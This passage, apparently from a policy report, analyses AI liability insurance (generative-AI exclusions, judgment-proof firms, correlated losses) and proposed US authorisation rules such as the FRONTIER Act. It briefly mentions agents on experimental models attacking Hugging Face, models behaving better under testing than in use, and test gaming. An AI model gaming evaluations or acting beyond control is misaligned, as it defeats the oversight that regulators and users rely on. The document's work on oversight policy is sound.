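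The triage vendor should look for a third form, CG 35 08, which applies to insurance for products and completed work. Its text, published as the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A general-purpose model fits that definition even if the vendor uses it only to produce a flag.

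The vendor's professional liability policy may not pay either, because policies for technology companies often exclude bodily injury. The vendor could therefore hold both policies and still have no cover for its $6 million share. The ISO forms do not change the hospital's malpractice insurance, which is a separate policy, but Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies as well. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, which applies to almost any use of AI.

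The words "arising out of" will probably cause disputes. Many American courts read this phrase as requiring only a loose connection between a loss and its cause, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. If a nurse misread an accurate AI summary and a patient was injured, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the hospital could argue that it arose out of the nurse's mistake.

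It is hard to tell how many policies now contain these exclusions. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but an insurer with permission need not add them to every policy. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still did not address AI and that the market had no clear standard. By November, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally was saying that insurers were adding AI exclusions to policies faster than they were adding AI cover (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so it stands to gain if insurers start to cover it.

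John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable because so many business tools now contain generative AI that a broad exclusion could remove cover for ordinary accidents.

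### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Performance cover pays when a model does worse than the insurer expected, while liability cover pays when somebody sues. Buyers need to distinguish the two because a triage vendor with only performance cover might get money to refund the hospital but none to compensate an injured patient.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can cover legal claims after an AI system underperforms. Armilla assesses the model first. A later drop in performance triggers payment only if the model falls below the level Armilla originally expected, so the baseline in the policy matters as much as the coverage limit.

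The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, links insurance to certification under AIUC-1, a standard it developed for AI agents. The standard covers risks such as false answers, data leaks and unsafe actions. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance based on this certification in early 2026. A certifier that pays for failures has more reason to test strictly than one that collects the certification fee while other insurers carry the risk, so a buyer should ask who would pay a claim.

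Even the largest developers have had difficulty buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic had agreed the previous month to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

A policy's headline limit may also overstate what the insurer will pay. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers one data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all the lawsuits come from the same error. The same cap could apply if one faulty model update injured patients in 50 hospitals.

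### Firms that cannot pay in full

A firm's inability to pay makes accidents more likely as well as leaving victims short. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If harm L occurs with probability p and the firm can pay at most A, then:

Expected payment = p × the smaller of L and A

Suppose a developer with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm:

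Expected harm = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

Expected payment = 1% × $100 million = $1 million

The developer may therefore release a model that does more harm than good, and may spend too little on safety. Suppose an $800,000 test would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only $500,000, so a developer interested only in profit would skip it.

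That result assumes strict liability. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence law, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would expect a careful developer to run the test, running it would save the developer the full $1 million, so the test would be worth buying.

The developer would have little reason to insure itself voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 million, and nine-tenths of it would pay for losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims. This is the main argument for a financial responsibility requirement. If the law required the developer to buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer could check whether it had run the $800,000 test, running the test would cut the premium from $10 million to $5 million, a net saving of $4.2 million.

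There is good evidence that this can work. Boomhower (2019) studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state required them to show they could pay for environmental damage. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

But compulsory insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful the developer is. The developer would pay the same $10 million whether or not it ran the test, and would lose nothing further in a disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that it may then be better to require firms to hold assets of their own. Either requirement can also exclude firms that cannot afford the premium or the assets, even if their products do more good than harm. The best requirement may therefore be lower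 than the full possible harm.

Shavell modelled precautions that make an accident less likely, whereas Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, considered precautions that make it less harmful. An example is trying a new version of the triage tool in two hospitals before releasing it to 200. Kim and Koh found that it could be best to ban the activity altogether for those who cannot pay.

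### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance protects a firm from the cost of its mistakes, so the firm has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, discounts and conditions outweigh this effect.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for insurers on the grounds that government regulators on average have no advantage in information and are not paid for performance. Car insurance offers some support for this case, since American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, which individual drivers could not easily have organised.

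The evidence from cyber insurance is less encouraging. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that after a data breach, the lawyers who manage the response often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because claimants might obtain the report. Insurers commonly help choose these lawyers. This may reduce the cost of one claim, but it deprives insurers of information that could prevent the next. Trout also cites insurers that have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

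Trout concludes that insurers could do the most to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and much less to improve ordinary product safety, where customers already put pressure on sellers. Trout would therefore require the leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that they jointly own. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that insurers sharing such large risks would no longer compete with one another, and so would have reason to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

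The argument is plausible, but it relies on a nuclear insurance pool covering reactors that a public regulator also licenses and inspects. The pool is therefore weak evidence that insurers could do the job alone. If a single insurer covered every developer, its mistakes would affect them all. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the 2025 research.

The current exclusions, however, remove an insurer's financial reason to inspect a customer's AI. They may persuade some companies to use less AI, but they provide no guidance on using it more safely.

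### Scarce data and losses that arrive together

Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have few comparable records for AI, and a new model may behave differently from the one that led to last year's claims. In the $1 billion example, the fair premium would be $1 million if the chance of disaster were 0.1%, and $50 million if it were 5%. Without better evidence, an insurer has to guess, charge for the worst case or refuse cover. Questions designed for cyber insurance may not help much, since Hinton reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

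Correlated claims would remain a problem even if insurers knew the odds exactly. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves a factory's entire defective production run, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. A similar problem could arise across an insurer's whole business if many of the companies it covers use the same model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. The expected total loss is $100 million in both rows below.

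| How the vendors fail | What the insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Independently | Usually close to $100 million, and almost never more than $200 million |
| All together, because they share a faulty model | Nothing in 99 years out of 100, and $10 billion in the other |

In the first case, the insurer can pay each year's claims from that year's premiums. In the second, it needs access to $10 billion at all times. The insurer could limit how many of its customers rely on the same model, but only a few companies make the leading models.

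A catastrophe may cause more damage than private insurers can cover. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include some of the disasters that worry governments most. In 2025, Trout thought that Microsoft or Google could probably pay a $20 billion judgment but that most AI start-ups could not.

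Congress dealt with a similar gap after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required commercial insurers to offer the cover again and committed the government to share the largest losses, without charging insurers a premium in advance. Trout suggests that a government backing AI risks should charge developers according to the danger they pose. Free protection would give developers the same weak incentive to prevent harm as the firm in Shavell's example, except that taxpayers would bear the loss instead of the victims.

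## Writing an authorisation rule for AI

To require approval for high-risk AI, a legislature would have to decide what needs permission, who grants it, what happens if officials miss a deadline, and whether a permit affects an injured person's claim. Saparning proposes settling some of these questions with a formula that scores AI deployments, although two of its five scales are reversed. The most detailed bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the government suspend a dangerous model but would not require anyone to approve the model first.

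### What needs permission

A law can license a developer, a model, the developer's internal use of the model, or a particular deployment. Saparning chooses deployments, arguing that legal harm occurs there. It defines each deployment by the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of human staff, the technical controls and the intended use. A hospital might therefore get permission to summarise patients' notes with a model but not to rank arriving patients with it.

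That is a good reason to license the triage tool as a deployment, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only from deployment would not have covered them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also warn that models can be stolen before release. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but anyone who steals an unreleased model's weights can run it.

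Licensing a training run would catch these risks earliest, but at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so the regulator could judge only the developer's security and plans. A more workable law would require frontier developers to get permission before they release a new model or use it widely inside the company, and require vendors to get separate permission for high-risk uses such as triage.

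### Setting the threshold

Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, and counts later training as well as the original run. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to refine would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered.

The Act places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had almost no revenue would not face the heavier duties, however capable its models were.

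Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. A regulator should be able to raise or lower the threshold, and to extend the rule to a model whose test results show a dangerous ability.

None of this addresses the triage tool, which could injure a patient whatever the size of its model. For deployments, the rule should set its threshold by how a system is used, as the EU's list of high-risk systems does.

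### Saparning's score

Saparning would give each deployment five scores from 0 to 100. A jurisdiction would set a threshold for each score, and in high-risk settings the system would have to meet all five thresholds. Suppose every threshold is 70 and the triage tool gets the scores below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Score | What it measures | Tool's score | Meets 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
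| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 82 | Yes |
| Alignment | Fit with intended goals, professional norms and rules | 78 | Yes |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination | 74 | Yes |
| Control | Reliability of human override and shutdown | 65 | No |
| Auditability | Completeness of logs and records | 90 | Yes |

The average is:

(82 + 78 + 74 + 65 + 90) ÷ 5 = 77.8

The regulator would still refuse permission, because Control is below 70. This is a sensible rule for a hospital, because excellent records would help investigators after an accident but would not give a nurse a practical way to overrule the tool.

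Where safety is critical, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's margin of error to pass. If the Externality score were 74, give or take 6, its lower end would be 68 and the tool would fail on that score too. The vendor could narrow the margin by testing the tool on more patients, so it has a reason to gather better evidence.

The regulator could also approve the tool with conditions. If Control was low because nurses looked only at the patients the tool flagged, the permit could require a nurse to assess every patient.

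The scheme defines two of its scores backwards. Saparning defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and Externality as the magnitude of effects on third parties, but requires high scores on both. Under a literal reading, a very dangerous tool with a Risk score of 95 would pass and a very safe one with a score of 5 would fail. High scores are evidently meant to be good, because Saparning elsewhere treats a falling Risk score as a reason to suspend permission. Reversing both scales, for example by subtracting the amount of harm from 100, and renaming them "safety" and "protection of third parties" would fix the error.

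A smaller problem is that the formula compares the lowest of the five scores with several thresholds, which works only if all the thresholds are the same. If a hospital regulator set thresholds of 90 for Control and 60 for Auditability, it would have to compare each score with its own threshold.

Even with a corrected formula, the hardest work would be defining the tests and how to score them. Saparning calls for standard tests but does not specify them, or explain how a test of human override becomes a 65 instead of a 75, a difference that decides whether the hospital can use the tool. A legislature that adopted the score would in practice let whoever wrote the tests decide. Saparning notes that vendors will try to game the tests. Its five separate requirements stop a vendor from offsetting poor safety with high accuracy, but a vendor can still train a system to do well on each test.

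### What a signed certificate proves

If the tool passed, the issuer in Saparning's system would collect the evidence and the decision in an audit file and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would then issue a digital certificate containing the hash and stating what the tool may do, under what conditions and until when. The issuer would sign the certificate with a secret key, and a hospital could check the signature with the matching public key. The hospital could also recompute the hash to check whether the file had been altered.

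These checks would prove who issued the certificate and that nobody had changed it or the file since, but not that the evidence was true. If the vendor invented its test results before the issuer computed the hash, the checks would still pass. Saparning claims that a mismatch would expose fake audits, but it would expose only those altered after the hash was computed.

A signature also does not give the certificate legal force. A hospital could lawfully run the tool without a certificate unless a statute prohibited it, and would lose nothing by doing so unless a contract made the certificate a condition of insurance or purchase. Saparning expects insurers to adopt the system first, in 2026 and 2027, and legislators to follow by 2029. Until legislators acted, refusing a certificate would have an effect only where a contract required one, and the vendor could still sell the tool to a hospital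 whose insurer did not require it.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell explain that in drug-style approval, the duty to test and the regulator's power to refuse reinforce each other, because a firm that wants approval will test more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also need approval for their future products, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

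Frontier AI lacks several conditions that make authorisation work for drugs. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and researchers can pool data from thousands of people who took it. A model's behaviour can change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software. It may then be unclear whether the result is a new product, or whether evidence about one version applies to another.

Testing is a harder problem. Doctors know that a drug may damage the liver, and a trial can estimate how often it does. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, or reliable estimates of how likely each one is. Testers who attack a model to find dangerous behaviour tend to find the dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model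 may also behave better during a test than in use.

A regulator may not see every test of a model, or even know that the model exists. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could report it, though training methods that need less would make such reports less useful.

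Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists learned how to run better trials. Incident reports and standard tests could similarly help create the conditions for AI approval, and the EU and several American states now require some incident reporting.

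The FDA's use of stand-in measures may be worth copying too. It approves some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before it knows whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to authorise a model that completed a serious cyberattack in a sealed test environment, without estimating how many criminals would use it. A poor stand-in measure would mislead the regulator, so officials would need to compare test results with later incidents.

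The main weakness of learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that society may not recover from the worst accidents. Their objections are also much weaker for specific uses. The triage tool has one purpose, and researchers can count the urgent patients it misses. Legislators can require permission for tools like that without waiting for a science of catastrophic risk.

### Who decides, and by when

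The regulator can examine the evidence itself or rely on private experts. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would give an opinion on that response a week later. The Act itself would not force the developer to make the changes, though regulations under it might.

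Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes that Congress would not fix one testing method in law. Verifiers could compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, worries about private testers paid by the companies they judge. Before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has a long tradition of testing how products fail.

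The Act would make a verifier prove its independence from the AI industry, but each developer would still choose its own verifier. A verifier that feared losing a large client might be lenient with it, and delegated checks at Boeing carried the same risk. The government could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fee.

The standard that verifiers would apply is also troubling. The Act treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfied:

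p × $1 trillion < $50 billion

So p could be anything below 5%, and the public would have to accept more danger from a more useful model. Few people would board an airliner certified on that basis, so a legislature should also set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

An authorisation rule has to state what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. Under American drug law, a company may start a human trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could likewise let minor updates go ahead after a fixed period unless the regulator objects, but require explicit approval for a new frontier model. If these models were also approved automatically, a developer could release one by submitting more evidence than officials had time to read.

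Treating silence as refusal lets a slow regulator block a product by doing nothing. The applicant should therefore be able to get its fee back and ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. Saparning sets no deadline and does not deal with silence.

### Updates, suspension and appeal

A permit should name the model version it covers. It could allow changes that the applicant described and tested in advance, as the FDA does for AI devices, and require new permission for any other change. The law would also have to require the developer to warn customers before changing a model, because a customer such as the triage vendor cannot report a change it does not know about.

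When a developer substantially changes how it deploys a model, the FRONTIER Act requires only a new public report. The Act counts releasing the model's weights as such a change, which is right for a disclosure rule because a model that was safe enough behind a company's filters may not be safe once users can remove them.

Saparning would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators each terminate a permit, and would suspend permission automatically if a score fell below its threshold. Both ideas need limits. An insurer should be free to stop covering a risky hospital, but not to make a lawful tool illegal. Automatic suspension could switch off the triage tool during a night shift. Unless the tool posed an immediate danger, the hospital should have time to bring in more nurses first.

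The emergency procedure is the most carefully drafted part of the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too urgent.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of that request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction.

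These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection than the June 2026 directive did. But the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could end without a judge considering the evidence. Courts should be able to review a provisional order within days, but should leave it in force unless it is clearly unjustified.

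The Act would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. Commerce might still be able to issue another export order, because it based the June directive on possible diversion to foreign military intelligence and could argue that this is a different ground.

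### Liability and insurance

An authorisation law should state whether a permit protects its holder from injury claims. If Congress leaves this unclear, courts may spend decades working it out, as they did with medical devices. Under the simplest rule, a permit can be evidence of care but never bars a claim. A complete defence would be justified, if at all, only for a danger that the regulator had examined and expressly accepted.

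The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, so the triage patient could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The Act does not require developers to carry insurance. Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care, as Shavell calculated, and this is a good argument for requiring insurance, at least for companies that could cause harm far exceeding their assets.

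Under the Act, if a model that verifiers had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might risk a claim for billions of dollars in return for an inspection fee. But the Act removes liability for carelessness, which leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main penalty for poor work. Capping what a careless verifier owes, and requiring it to insure up to the cap, would preserve some incentive to inspect carefully.

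Saparning's plan for insurers has a different flaw. A hospital would lose its liability cover if it used a tool whose certificate had been revoked. That would discourage hospitals from using such tools, but a patient injured by one might find no insurer to pay. British law deals with a similar problem in car insurance. Insurers must pay many victims even when the driver broke the policy's terms, but they can recover the money from the driver. An AI law could likewise make insurers pay injured patients and let them recover the money from the hospital.

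Other proposals would change who pays without requiring a permit. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill for states would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute, an advocacy group, argues that developers' contracts push liability onto vendors who can do little to test the underlying model. A Democrat in the U.S. House released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Either approach would help the triage patient more than a rule about catastrophic risk would.

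### Would licensing work in practice?

A regulator needs staff who understand the systems, and Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough of them. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to supervise, however, and fees could pay for the work. If developers submitted 20 models a year and paid about as much for each as a drug company pays for an application, the regulator would collect:

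20 × $4.6 million = $92 million

That would pay for roughly 300 specialists at $300,000 each. The regulator would still struggle to match the shares that AI companies offer their staff, but lack of money need not be the main obstacle. Licensing thousands of hospital and hiring tools would take many more people, which is a reason to use existing regulators such as the FDA in fields they already know.

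Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. Saparning unintentionally strengthens this objection by listing a "strategic moat", "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the consequences of controlling certification. A legislature should therefore avoid giving one private company control of the scoring system. It can exempt small developers from rules about frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act largely does, but exempting a small triage vendor would make little sense, because its tool could injure a patient as badly as a large company's. The vendor should pay a lower fee, as small device makers already do, but meet the same standard.

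Permission before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others, because nobody can recall a copy that a user has downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not reach a stranger running a copy at home.

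Defenders of open models argue that these models let outside researchers study AI and keep customers from depending on a few sellers. Those benefits are real and count against a general ban. A fairer rule would have the regulator test each model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and approve the release if the model is still not dangerous.

Foreign developers can ignore an American rule about training, and lighter rules elsewhere may attract laboratories. Carpenter and Ezell point out that competition between countries does not always weaken standards. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American approach. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since somebody can copy a model across a border in minutes. Deployment permits are harder to avoid by training abroad, because a hospital would need one for its triage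 tool wherever the developer had trained the model.

### The proposals in Congress

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like any bill, it will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

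Under the Act, a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing an annual statement of its owners and contact details and paying a fee. This is registration rather than authorisation, because officials could not refuse a complete filing on safety grounds. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year. Most breaches could cost up to $1 million for each day they lasted. All frontier developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, which California's SB 53 did not cover.

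The main objection is to the Act's effect on state law. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although courts would have to decide whether "new" means that any duties already in force would survive. States also could not use such risks as grounds for requiring developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and the Act would not create a federal licence. In return, state attorneys general could choose to help enforce most of the federal rules.

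An earlier draft, published in June, would have barred state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it, Insurance Journal reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sparing developers from following several similar rules is a weak reason to stop states from going further when the federal rule contains no approval requirement.

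Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block an unsafe release. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also want to require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials would need to know about each model in advance to block its release, so the bill would have to include a notice period.

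The Senate plan would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the plan's most contested point was who should run the safety tests, and that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to do the testing. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

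The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to authorisation. It would make developers of the largest systems join an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, according to Biometric Update. Developers that deployed without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But joining a testing programme is different from passing a test, and the bill leaves the design of a permanent system for later. The bill has not become law.

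Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new duties for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including risk assessments, outside testing, and government evaluators or other outsiders working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's plan is an outline for legislation, and Anthropic has also drafted a bill.

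Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival, so Congress should not let it write the details. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise but asks who would set the criteria.

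The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, 2026, would go further by requiring independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers. It would ban the most dangerous ones. The Act is an advocacy group's proposal and has no known sponsor in Congress. The most serious objection to it, which Carpenter and Ezell raise about all such rules, is that reliable tests for catastrophic risk may not exist yet. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* had already proposed permits based on private audits. A new federal office would review the audits and make the final decision, and it could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit.

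Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the ban would cover today's AI. Lorica raises a similar problem with bans on AI that improves itself, asking whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves training software. A licensing agency could decide such cases one at a time, whereas a ban needs a precise definition from the start.

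If Congress enacted the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Amodei's plan, the institute's proposal or the Sanders–Casar ban without adding a preemption clause, state laws such as SB 53 would generally stay in force except where they conflicted with the federal law.

The table compares the six main proposals. A dash marks a point on which public descriptions of the proposal give no detail.

| Proposal | Is the activity unlawful without a yes? | Who decides, on whose evidence? | Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn? | What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it? | Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that? |
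|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No; large developers must register, but nobody approves the model | The Commerce Secretary, on verifiers' reports and the department's own assessment | No yes is needed, but the Secretary can restrict or suspend a model in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches, sought by federal or participating state attorneys general; up to $10 million a day or prison for defying an order, sought by the federal government | The developer can still owe damages; verifiers are largely immune |
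| Senate negotiators' draft | Not in general; the government could block an unsafe release | Undecided | A company could challenge a block in court | — | — |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment is unlawful unless the developer joins the testing programme | The Energy Department, on its tests and the developer's information | — | At least $1 million a day, sought by the federal government | — |
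| Amodei's plan | Not in general; the government could block risky training | The government, on developers' assessments and outside tests | The developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next | — | — |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use and deployment are unlawful before independent testing | Independent testers | — | — | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The ban allows no yes for superintelligence | Congress, through the bill's definitions | There is no yes to withdraw | — | — |
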